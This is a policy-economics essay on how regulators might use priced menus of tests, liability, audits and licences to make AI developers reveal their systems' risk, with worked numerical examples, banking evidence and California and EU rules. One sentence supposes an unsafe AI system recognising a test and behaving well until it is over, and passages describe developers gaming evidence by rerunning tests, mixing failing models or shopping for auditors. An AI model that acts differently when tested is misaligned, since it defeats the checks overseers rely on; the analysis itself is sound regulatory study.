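Each tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below the curve except where they touch, so a developer who picks a contract meant for another type expects a lower payoff. The regulator can therefore use the thresholds it would choose if it knew every developer's q. Proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting their true probabilities, rely on the same kind of curve.

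### A menu for two types

In Shi and colleagues' numerical example, a test gives each product a score. Scores average 0 for bad products and 1 for good ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The effect size is the gap between the two averages. A pass is worth 100, in any unit of money, and at most 25% of passes may be false.

For a developer with q = 0.8, the regulator sets a threshold of 0.004, which requires a score above 2.65. The test costs 1.3, and this developer expects only to break even. If there is also a safer developer with q = 0.5, the 25% limit allows it a threshold of about 0.175, which requires a score above 0.93.

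| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a bad product passes | 0.4% | 17.5% |
| Chance that a good product passes | 4.9% | 52.6% |
| Expected reward if q = 0.8 | 1.3 | 24.5 |
| Expected reward if q = 0.5 | 2.7 | 35.1 |

If both tests cost 1.3, both developers choose the lenient one, and 57% of the riskier developer's passes will be false.

A surcharge on the lenient test can separate riskier developers from safer ones. The riskier developer would pay up to 23.2 extra for the lenient test, and the safer one up to 32.4. Leniency is worth more to the safer developer because it raises a good product's chance of passing by about 48 percentage points, and a bad one's by only 17. With any surcharge between those limits, the riskier developer chooses the strict test and the safer one chooses the lenient test. Including the basic cost of 1.3, the total price of the lenient test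 must be between about 24.5 and 33.7. At a total price of 29, for example, the riskier developer would lose 4.5 on average by taking the lenient test, while the safer one would gain 6.1, compared with 1.4 from the strict test.

The lenient test therefore has to cost more than the strict one, whereas developers usually pay more for a more demanding evaluation.

More types of developer narrow the range of workable prices. If there were developers at every value of q from 0.5 to 0.8, each would have a contract with its own threshold, and developers with nearby values of q would be tempted to choose that contract instead of their own. The test for q = 0.5 would then have to cost about 29.3.

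Suppose 100 developers apply, half of each type, so that on average 35 products are good and 65 are bad. A single standard that limits false passes to 25% of all passes has a threshold of about 0.042 and passes 8.1 good products and 2.7 bad ones. The menu passes 13.6 good products and 4.5 bad ones, so it approves far more good products with the same proportion of false passes.

Most of that gain comes from the price. If the regulator offered only the lenient test, at a price of 29, the riskier developers would stay out and 13.2 good products would pass. Adding the strict option raises that number by only about 0.5, because the strict test fails 95% of good products.

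The menu also passes more bad products than the single standard, 4.5 against 2.7. That may be acceptable for drugs of modest benefit. For AI systems that could do great harm, limiting the share of false passes is a poor target, and a limit of 25% would be far too high. If the regulator counted a false pass as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the thresholds would drop to about 0.0025 for q = 0.5 and 0.000014 for q = 0.8, and fewer than 4% of good products would pass even the easier test. A menu can make better use of a weak test, but when the stakes are high the regulator needs a test that is better at telling good products from bad ones.

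### What it costs to get truthful choices

A regulator who knew that a developer had q = 0.5 could charge it 35.1 for the lenient test and leave it with nothing. When the test costs 29, the developer keeps 6.1, which is its information rent. The regulator cannot remove all of this rent, because the developer can always take the strict test and expect to gain 1.4. Shi and colleagues call the other 4.7 the screening cost, the extra that developers gain from a menu compared with a single contract designed for the riskiest type. Both measures are averages over all developers, and in this example the riskier ones gain nothing.

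The paper claims that a regulator who sets the rewards as well as the costs can make the screening cost as small as it likes by choosing a curve G that barely bends. With the smallest bend that Shi and colleagues plot, the q = 0.5 developer is offered a lenient test that, by their formulas, costs 3.2 and pays only 12.9 for a pass, while the strict test still pays 100.

But a menu that leaves developers so little rent is fragile. The riskier developer would lose only about 0.0016 by choosing the lenient test, so a tiny error in its estimate or the regulator's could change its choice. To make choices reliable, the regulator has to make the wrong contract clearly worse, which requires leaving developers more rent.

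A regulator usually can't set the reward, because the profit from an approved product comes from customers. Shi and colleagues therefore also consider menus in which every contract has the same reward. For a continuous range of types, only one set of costs then separates them, and the screening cost can no longer shrink towards zero. The regulator collects a surcharge from safer developers, so this cost doesn't come out of the public budget, and those developers still do better than they would under the single strict contract.

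With equal rewards, a more accurate test can make it impossible to separate the developers. Suppose good products score 3 on average instead of 1. The 25% limit then allows thresholds of about 0.079 for the riskier developer (q = 0.8) and 0.33 for the safer one (q = 0.5). Good products pass 94% of the time under the stricter threshold and 99% under the lenient one, so a developer confident that its product is good gains little from leniency. Bad products pass 25 percentage points more often under the lenient threshold. The riskier developer would now pay up to 21 extra for the lenient test and the safer one only 15, so any surcharge that deters the riskier developer also deters the safer one.

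In general, good products' chance of passing must increase faster than bad products' as the threshold rises. Tests of this kind meet that condition up to a threshold of about 0.31 when the effect size is 1, but only up to 0.16 when it is 2. A regulator with a very good test needs a menu less, because even the strict threshold passes most good products.

Varying only the reward doesn't work either. An appendix to the paper shows that contracts with equal costs can separate types only if β(τ)/τ rises as the test becomes more lenient. For ordinary tests this ratio falls, from about 12 to 3 in the two-type example. If both tests cost 1.3 and the strict one pays 100, the lenient one would have to pay more than 7.6 to attract the safer developer and less than 5.3 to deter the riskier one, which is impossible.

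The regulator may also be wrong about the power of its test. Shi and colleagues examine what happens when a menu with equal rewards is designed for an effect size of 1 but the true effect size is different. The share of false passes hardly exceeds the limit if the true effect is larger, but can exceed it by a lot if the effect is smaller, mainly in the lenient contracts meant for safer developers. Their results suggest designing the menu for the weakest plausible effect.

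In the two-type menu, if the lenient test costs 29 and the true effect size is 0.8, false passes rise to 28% of the safer developer's passes. The riskier developer takes neither test, because it can no longer expect to recover the cost of either.

This analysis covers mistakes about how often good products pass, but it assumes that the regulator knows exactly how often bad ones pass. That assumption fails if an unsafe AI system can recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

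### What could serve as the price in AI

In the model, both tests use the same trial and differ only in the pass mark. Stricter AI evaluations are usually also longer and more intrusive, which makes the strict regime more expensive for the developer. The price of the light regime has to make up that difference before the menu can separate developers by risk. Shi and colleagues leave menus that also vary the amount of testing to later work.

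An upfront fee is the closest match to C. For drugs, they suggest that the US Food and Drug Administration could, in principle, require extra trials or a financial down payment. If a pass is worth $1 billion, the fee in the two-type example would have to be between $232 million and $324 million, hundreds of times the cost of the 7.8-week evaluation. The regulator also has to know roughly what a pass is worth, because a fee of $280 million separates the two types only if a pass is worth between about $865 million and $1.2 billion.

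Wider liability could work better, because a developer with a riskier system expects to pay more often. Suppose the regulator drops the surcharge, and a developer that chose the lenient test must pay damages if its system passes and turns out to be unsafe. In the two-type example, the chance of having to pay is 14% for the riskier developer and about 9% for the safer one. Damages between about 166 and 370 would then lead the two developers to choose different tests. The upper limit is 2.2 times the lower one, compared with 1.4 times for the surcharge, so the regulator has more room for error.

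Liability can separate the types even where no fee can. With the more accurate test, the riskier developer would pay more for leniency, but damages of between about 80 and 92 would still separate the types. These figures assume that every unsafe system is discovered and that the developer pays in full. If only half were discovered, the damages would have to double. With the weaker test, the damages needed exceed 100, the full value of a pass, even if every unsafe system is discovered, and a small company might go bankrupt before paying them.

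A developer that posts a bond hands over the money in advance and gets it back if no harm appears. This reduces the risk that the developer cannot pay, but it ties up capital for as long as the regulator waits to see whether harm appears.

Requiring insurance under the light regime could also provide the price, but its effect depends on what the insurer knows. If the insurer can't tell developers apart, it charges them all the same premium, which works like a fee. If it examines each system and charges more for risky ones, the premium tracks risk, but the insurer's evaluation has already revealed that risk, so the developer's choice adds little information.

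The regulator could also limit use under the light regime, so that a developer who chooses it may release its system only to a small number of customers. This reduces the reward but not the upfront cost, so on its own it runs into the problem with equal costs. A limit strict enough to deter the riskier developer would deter the safer one too. The limit would still reduce the harm from a false pass, a benefit not included in the model, but the regulator would have to combine it with a fee or liability to learn anything from the developer's choice.

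## When developers' choices do not reveal risk

The menus in the last section assume that a developer knows how risky its system is, bears the full consequences of a wrong choice, differs from other developers only in that risk, and can influence the evidence only by building a better system. If any of these four assumptions fails, a developer's choice may depend on something other than risk, such as its confidence or how much money it has.

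### Developers that misjudge their own risk

In the two-type example from the last section, the strict test costs 1.3, the lenient one costs 29, and a pass is worth 100. At those prices, a developer will prefer the lenient test if it thinks the chance that its product is bad is below about 65%, whether or not that estimate is right.

Suppose half of the 50 riskier developers are overconfident and put the chance that their product is bad at 50% when it is really 80%. They choose the lenient test, which raises the number of bad products that pass from 4.5 to 8 and their share of all passes from 25% to 33%. The regulator cannot detect the overconfidence from developers' choices, because safe developers choose the lenient test too.

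If no developer knew anything about its own system beyond the industry average, they would all choose the same regime, and the regulator would in effect have a single standard.

A menu rewards developers for learning more before they choose. Suppose a developer thinks its chance of having a bad product is equally likely to be 50% or 80%. If a pass is worth $1 billion, the developer expects to gain about $8 million by choosing now and about $30 million if it can first learn which figure is right. It should therefore be willing to spend a little over $20 million on internal testing. But that testing helps only with dangers it can detect.

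### Developers that cannot pay

Liability can separate high-risk developers from low-risk ones only if they expect to pay for the harm they cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explains how limited assets weaken that expectation. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so if it has assets of $1 billion and might cause $10 billion of harm, it takes precautions as though the harm were $1 billion. It also takes on too many risky activities and has less reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay.

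In the liability version of the two-type menu, damages of 250 for an unsafe system that passes the lenient test would separate the two types if developers could pay in full. A riskier developer with at least 250 to lose expects to pay 35 in damages for an advantage worth 23, so it chooses the strict test. A poorer developer with an equally risky system chooses the lenient test because its assets, including the profit from a pass, total only 150, so it expects to pay only 21.

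An upfront fee avoids this problem because the developer pays before anything goes wrong. But a small company with a safe system may be unable to raise the money.

### Private and social losses

Even a wealthy developer takes harm to others into account only to the extent that customers, courts or regulators make it pay for that harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies how far the market alone would make it pay. In the paper's economic model, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The supplier decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm can add its own safety training. Accidents, such as bad legal advice to a customer, cost the firms money. The supplier benefits from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer language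 model.

The supplier gets only part of that benefit, so it may invest too little even from the industry's point of view. Suppose firms pay by subscription, the supplier has half the bargaining power, and the value of its safety data to the firms grows with the square root of the amount. If the firms also do some safety training, Tsoy's formulas imply that the supplier uses about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms then make up the shortfall, each paying separately for work the supplier could have done once for all of them. If the firms do no safety training, the shortfall can make the product less safe.

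Competition generally leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because lower accident costs help each firm take business from its rivals.

Making the supplier liable does not necessarily help. If the regulator only shifts existing liability from the firms to the supplier, the supplier raises its fees and investment stays the same. Additional liability makes safety training more worthwhile, but it also reduces sales, which lowers the return on training. The first effect is larger when training can prevent most accidents.

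Tsoy also considers harm to consumers that nobody compensates. Counting this harm does not always raise the best level of investment. Safety training lowers the firms' costs, so they sell more, and higher sales bring more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

These results come from a theoretical model that excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. In the model, an accident costs the firm that causes it. The gap between the developer's losses and society's is probably wider for a cyberattack or a weapon, because most victims have no dealings with the developer and may never trace the harm back to it.

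### Developers that differ in more than risk

In the two-type menu, a pass is worth 100 to every developer. Suppose instead that it is worth 200 to the riskier developer and 50 to the safer one. The lenient test's advantage is then worth 46 to the riskier developer and 16 to the safer one. With a surcharge of 27.7, the riskier developer buys the lenient test and the safer one takes the strict test, the reverse of what the regulator intended. This could easily happen in AI, because the most capable systems may be the most profitable and the most dangerous.

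The regulator could set the surcharge as a share of what a pass is worth to each developer. A share between about 23% and 32% would separate the two types in the example. However, the regulator would have to collect the surcharge before the result was known, when revenue can only be estimated. A royalty on systems that pass would be easier to calculate, but it only reduces the reward for passing, and differences in reward alone cannot separate the types.

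Risk can also vary along more than one dimension. One system may be dangerous in a hacker's hands but useless for making a weapon, and another may be the reverse. Regulators therefore tend to set several requirements at once, which can make a perfect menu impossible.

### When two failing models make a passing one

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* examines when a regulator that sees only test results can deter every provider that breaks a rule and keep every provider that follows it in the market. As in the menu that Bates and colleagues propose, each provider pays an entry fee and picks a licence that limits its earnings according to its test results. For this to work, a provider that breaks the rule must not expect to earn more than the fee from any licence, and every other provider must expect to do so from at least one.

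In this model, providers differ only in their evidence distribution, which is the probability of each possible test result. The main theorem shows that a menu with both properties exists if and only if the distributions that break the rule form a closed and convex set. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, so a system exactly at the limit fails. "Convex" means that any mixture of two failing distributions also fails.

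Suppose a regulator requires an AI system that sorts patients to catch more than 90% of emergencies and send fewer than 10% of minor cases to hospital. A provider has two models. Model A sends too many minor cases to hospital, and model B misses too many emergencies.

| | Emergencies caught | Minor cases sent to hospital | Meets both requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 14% | No |
| Model B | 84% | 2% | No |
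| A or B at random for each patient | 91.5% | 8% | Yes |

No menu can exclude both failing models and admit the mixture. A provider's expected earnings from a licence are an average over the possible test results, so the mixture's earnings are halfway between those of A and B. If entry costs $10 million and a licence would earn A $9 million and B $9.8 million, it would earn the mixture $9.4 million, which is also too little to justify entry. The same is true of every other licence on a menu that excludes both models. A menu that excludes the mixture also excludes any single model that catches 91.5% of emergencies and sends 8% of minor cases to hospital, because that model's test results would look the same.

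It is debatable whether the mixture is a trick. If the provider really treats patients this way, its service meets both requirements and nobody has hidden anything. But every patient is sorted by one of two models that the regulator would have rejected, and the provider has improved neither model.

When the set of failing distributions is closed and convex, the regulator can design a licence from which a given compliant provider expects to profit and no failing provider does. Some way of scoring test results gives the compliant provider a higher average score than any failing distribution can reach. The regulator can base the licence's payout on that score, scaled so that no failing provider expects to earn more than the fee but the compliant provider does.

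A checklist usually breaks the convexity condition. A system fails if it misses any item, so the failing set is the union of the failing sets for each item, and a union of convex sets is usually not convex. Rules about the group that a system serves worst have the same problem, since they in effect set a separate requirement for each group. A single limit on an average, such as the share of harmful answers over all requests, satisfies the condition. A rule that fails a system only if it misses every item also satisfies it, but few safety regulators would want such a rule.

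*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* offers two ways around the problem. In one, the regulator treats every mixture of failing distributions as failing. In the example, the share of emergencies caught must then exceed the share of minor cases sent to hospital by more than 90 percentage points. A model that catches 95% of emergencies and sends 6% of minor cases to hospital would meet both original requirements but fail the new rule, as would half of the combinations that used to pass.

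Alternatively, the regulator can replace the checklist with one weighted average. Model A sorts 99% of emergencies and 86% of minor cases correctly, an average of 92.5%, and model B averages 91%. A pass mark of 90% admits both failing models. Raising it to 95% excludes them, but this has the same effect as banning the mixtures. In this example, the regulator must either exclude some good models or admit some bad ones.

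The first of the paper's three experiments simulates a test with three possible results and three prohibited distributions. A provider that switches between the distributions at random gets each result equally often. This evidence matches none of the prohibited distributions individually, so a regulator that compares it with each one separately grants a licence, but a regulator that also considers mixtures of them does not.

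In the second experiment, the researchers trained two models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by relying on the background. The first model had ordinary training, and the second was trained to improve results on the hardest group of photographs. The entry fee was 15 and a licence could pay at most 250. After 300 photographs to set up the comparison, the second model's licence grew to the maximum, while the first model never earned back its fee. This is a fairly easy case, because the regulator defined the failing set using the first model itself, mixed with random guesses, and a real regulator would rarely have such a close match.

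The third experiment tests a fairness rule, which requires the rates at which a model gives two groups a positive prediction to differ by less than 0.6. The regulator needs no list of failing distributions here. The provider bets on its own model, and the value of its licence rises or falls with each pair of people, one from each group, depending on whether their predictions differ. The share of pairs with different predictions overstates the gap between the groups' rates. When the true gap is 0.5, the share is 58%, which leaves very little margin below the limit. A provider with a gap of 0.5 therefore meets the rule but may stay out of the market, and providers start to take part only when the gap falls to about 0.45.

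All three experiments are small, and none involves a dangerous capability. The theorem assumes that providers know their own evidence distributions and care only about average profit. According to the paper, putting the burden of proof on providers may raise the cost of entry and favour large companies.

### Choosing which evidence to report

Developers can also influence the evidence without changing the system, for example by running a test several times and reporting only the best result. In the two-type menu, a bad product passes the lenient test 17.5% of the time. If the developer can run the test five times at no extra cost and report only the best run, the pass rate rises to 62%, assuming the runs are independent.

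The riskier developer can then expect a reward of 69 from the lenient test, well above the price of 29, so it no longer chooses the strict one. About 72% of its passes are false. A regulator that knew about the five runs could still separate the types, but only with a surcharge between about 63 and 68. If it believed there was only one run, it would set the surcharge far too low.

The regulator can prevent this by running the test itself or by requiring developers to report every run. A reporting requirement works only if the regulator can detect unreported runs.

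### How banks measured their own risk

Banking is the closest large test of what companies do when a regulator relies on the companies' own estimates of risk. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected. Riskier loans require more capital, but banks generally prefer to hold less because they consider it an expensive source of funds.

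Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany put into effect in 2007, a bank could choose how to calculate its capital requirement. The standardised approach used weights set by regulators. The internal ratings-based approach used the bank's own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default. The supervisor had to approve these models first.

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses data on individual German loans to study what happened. Banks that adopted the new approach moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time. Vig explains in an article from IMFS, a research institute in Frankfurt, that supervisors delayed each approval until they were comfortable with the model's reliability. A bank could therefore have some loans under its own models while others had not yet moved, and the researchers compared the two groups. They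 also compared loans to the same firm in the same year under both approaches, so differences between borrowers could not explain the results.

Banks reported lower chances of default for loans under their own models, but those loans defaulted more often and led to higher losses. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that the models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so a reported 1% chance of default might really be 1.5% to 2%. *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, an earlier paper on the same reform, found no such error for loans under the traditional approach.

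Honest mistakes could explain some of this, since the models were new and the financial crisis soon followed. But the crisis also affected loans under the standardised approach. Banks charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safer, which suggests their loan officers knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues also found that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from doing so.

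Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They compared different banks' risk estimates for the same borrowers, using large loans that several banks had made jointly. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from a low estimate, tended to report lower risk. Across a bank's portfolio, the estimated chance of default differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to raise a typical bank's main capital ratio by up to 33%.

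In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, responded with an output floor. A bank's capital requirement is based on its risk-weighted assets. Once the floor applies in full, a bank that uses its own models will have to use a figure for these assets that is at least 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. The Basel timetable starts at 50% and reaches 72.5% in 2028, and the EU reaches that level in 2030. If the standardised figure is $100 billion and the bank's models give $60 billion, the bank will have to use $72.5 billion. The floor limits the gain from underreporting but does not remove it, because a bank whose models give $80 billion can still use that figure.

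In a summary for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, Behn and colleagues argue that making the Basel rules more complex is unlikely to make banks more stable. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) recommends simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets without adjusting for risk. A bank cannot lower its capital requirement under this measure by changing its risk estimates, but the measure treats safe and risky loans alike.

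The comparison with AI is limited because Basel II was not a separating menu. Regulators did not set a price that would make a bank with risky loans prefer the standardised approach. Mainly large banks adopted internal models, because they could spread the high cost of compliance over more loans. The German evidence shows that supervisors can approve a company's risk model and still end up with estimates that are too low, but it does not show that a well-priced menu would fail.

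Underreporting would also be harder to detect in AI than in banking. A bank with 10,000 independent loans and a reported default rate of 1% should see about 100 defaults a year, so 200 would stand out. Suppose an AI developer releases three models a year and reports a 0.1% chance that each will cause a disaster, when the true chance is 1%. There is a 97% chance that a year will pass without a disaster, which would leave the regulator with almost no evidence that the estimate was ten times too low.

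## Where AI developers already choose their own scrutiny

Developers already choose much of their own scrutiny, although no regulator yet offers them a menu in which they must give something up to get the lighter option. They write the safety rules they promise to follow, decide which outsiders may test their models, and can sign the EU's code of practice or refuse. In California they will soon be able to buy an audit from a state-designated verifier. What these choices reveal about risk depends on which developers gain from the stricter option.

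### Safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published account of which capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve of the twenty had published one by December 2025.

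| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Intention to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The counts show only whether a topic appears, so a vague sentence scores the same as a detailed procedure. The last row is still worrying, because a test's strictness depends heavily on elicitation, and five companies stated no commitment to it.

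Companies also set their thresholds in different places. Anthropic's first weapons threshold covers help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Microsoft's "high" level covers similar help and also help that lets an expert develop a new threat. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. A company that used today's chatbots as its baseline would find a smaller increase in danger and could reach its threshold later. Some dangers appear in only a few frameworks. Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend), while Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

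Companies can revise these promises, and the main developers have both loosened and tightened theirs. OpenAI's second version, from April 2025, stopped tracking persuasion as a category of danger. It also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI judges that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind's third version, from September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's third version took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards if it had no significant lead over a competitor. If each company's caution depends on its rivals', the least cautious company can set the standard for all of them.

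California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, turned these promises into legal duties for the large developers it covers. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the thresholds. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

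These rules give a company a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is harder to violate than a detailed one. In the two-type menu, a surcharge on the lenient test made developers' choices informative. SB 53 instead puts a small surcharge on the strict option. A million-dollar penalty will hardly sway a company with billions in revenue, but its lawyers may still prefer cautious wording.

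*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the basic approach. It argues that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state should let them design their own practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and give government bodies the power to check it. Regulators then learn which practices work before writing any into law. This is a good reason to start with self-written rules, but its strength depends on how well the state can check what companies tell it.

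### Outside testing by invitation

Most testing by government institutes and independent evaluators happens because a developer agreed to it. The developer usually decides which model to share, how deeply the testers can look, and how long they have. In return, it gets expertise it may lack, such as a government's knowledge of weapons, and can tell customers that outsiders tested the model.

Economic theory gives a reason to expect nearly every developer to volunteer for testing. If tests are cheap and reliable, the safest developer will want one to stand out. Customers then assume the remaining developers are less safe than average, so the next safest agrees to a test too, and so on until only the least safe holds out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

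The argument holds only if customers notice a refusal and care about it. In AI, outsiders often don't know whether a developer turned testers away, ran out of time or never received a request. Customers also have little reason to punish a developer for risks that fall mainly on other people. Testing can also delay a release and expose the developer's secrets. So a lack of outside tests may be due to a risky system or only to a tight schedule.

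The testers' position also makes a good result weaker evidence. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). An evaluator that needs another invitation may soften its conclusions even if nobody pays it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators may have conflicts of interest when they sell services to the companies they test. It also notes that outside evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for their work, covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

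The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host in September 2026 could also check whether a company follows its own framework. But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can choose the evaluator and end the placement. Anthropic had already let a METR employee attack its monitoring systems for three weeks, so its pledge partly extended an existing practice. The pledge is therefore weaker evidence of what a company that has never let outsiders in would do.

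### Signing the European code

The EU AI Act imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, whether or not it signs the code of practice. Providers choose only how to show that they comply, either by following the code or in some other way.

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it complied with the transparency and copyright duties.

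The Commission offers signatories simpler and more predictable treatment. It checks mainly whether they follow the code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. It expects other providers to explain how their measures compare with the code, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The extra burden therefore falls on providers that decline to sign, unlike in SB 53.

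Even so, it is hard to infer a developer's risk from whether it signed the code. The code covers copyright as well as safety, so a company that fears lawsuits from publishers may refuse it however safe its models are. xAI, for example, accepted only the safety chapter. That chapter also applies only to providers of the most capable models, so for many of the smaller signatories, signing involved no promise to run safety evaluations.

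Signing the code may not be the stricter option. Signatories set their own level of acceptable risk, and a developer with something to hide might prefer to sign and follow a known procedure rather than face the open-ended questions the Commission could put to a non-signatory.

### Optional audits in California

In September 2026 California adopted two laws about who may audit AI systems. One provides for a register of auditors and sets rules for their independence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Under the other, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

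Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 explicitly bars making one a condition of developing or deploying a system in the state, and failing to meet one of its standards does not create liability by itself. The legislature also narrowed what counts as a covered audit. An earlier draft referred to assessing whether a system meets minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. The final laws refer instead to a company's internal controls, processes and systems, and a company with good procedures can still build a dangerous model.

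A developer that buys an audit gains something mainly if someone sues it. Under the ordinary negligence rule that the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites, people are responsible for injuries that they cause through lack of "ordinary care or skill". SB 813 went through three versions of what an audit would do in such a case:

- In the original, certification was an affirmative defence, so a developer could escape liability by proving that its system had a valid certificate when the injury happened.
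- The next version created a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The injured person would have had to prove otherwise.
- In the final law, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

A court can therefore consider the audit but does not have to side with the developer because of it. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, and courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the developer, because the auditor's report must describe each deficiency found, and a plaintiff could use any the company never fixed as evidence of carelessness.

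The size of the legal benefit affects which developers will want an audit. Suppose an audit costs $2 million. A safer developer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion in damages and a riskier one has a 5% chance, so their expected damages are $10 million and $50 million. If an audit gave a complete defence, both would buy one, because each would save much more than the audit costs. If it cut expected damages by only a tenth, it would save the safer developer $1 million and the riskier one $5 million, so only the riskier one would buy it.

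In this example, the weaker legal benefit leads the two types to choose differently, and the more dangerous system is examined more closely. But buyers would then be wrong to treat an audit as a mark of quality. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that certification under the original bill could bring both legal protection and a better reputation. A better reputation might attract safer developers, and the fear of leaving a record of unfixed deficiencies might deter riskier ones. Nobody knows yet which effect will be stronger, because courts have not yet applied the clause.

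A version of California's SB 813 analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had two levels, a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". If lawmakers had attached a different degree of legal protection to each level, developers could have chosen between two regimes. The final law dropped the two levels.

Governor Gavin Newsom soon sped up both laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, moved the deadlines for the designation criteria from January 2028 to May 2027 and for the register from January 2029 to December 2027. The ban on unregistered people selling covered audits still takes effect in January 2029. Newsom also asked for advice on whether to require large developers to host verifiers on site, and whether someone independent should check their safety frameworks.

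The resulting recommendations, published in November, would end much of developers' choice over their own scrutiny. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). None of this is binding without new legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports.

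### Choosing a private regulator

A developer that must undergo testing may still be able to choose its tester. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who was one of the four experts advising California, developed this idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents. Private regulators would compete to achieve them with their own rules and tests, and every developer in the market would have to hire one of these regulators. The government would monitor the regulators and could revoke their licences.

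The case for this system is that governments struggle to hire enough experts and to rewrite rules as fast as the technology changes. A private regulator that finds a cheaper way to detect the same dangers can win customers by charging developers less or delaying them less. Competition would then reduce the burden of evaluation without reducing safety.

Developers may look for the most lenient regulator. Suppose five licensed regulators miss 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 40% of unsafe systems. If developers chose at random, 18% of unsafe systems would pass. If every developer with an unsafe system knew which regulator was the most lenient and chose it, 40% would pass. The stricter regulators would also lose business, which would push them to relax their tests.

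A developer can shop for a favourable audit even when all auditors are equally strict. AB 1405 requires an auditor to give its report to the company it audited, and neither Californian law requires anyone to publish the findings. A developer could therefore hire three auditors and show only the most favourable report. If each auditor independently catches an unsafe system 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of the three misses it is 27%. A plaintiff's lawyers might obtain the other two reports, but only after someone had been hurt.

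California's independence rules do not prevent this. An auditor may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, although a designated verifier's pay may not depend on the result. An individual auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law allows them to accept one as soon as the audit ends.

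Hadfield and Clark propose that the government guard against lenient regulators by checking outcomes. A regulator that lets dangerous systems through would lose its licence, so leniency would stop being profitable. This can work where accidents are common enough to count, but it works badly for disasters so rare that most years pass without one. A bad regulator that approves 30 systems a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, still has a 22% chance of a clean record after five years.

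How the government pays regulators also matters. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han use evolutionary game theory to model a regulatory market in which companies and regulators gradually copy whichever strategies have the highest payoffs. They compare bounties, which reward regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, with what they call vigilant incentives, which pay every regulator except those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

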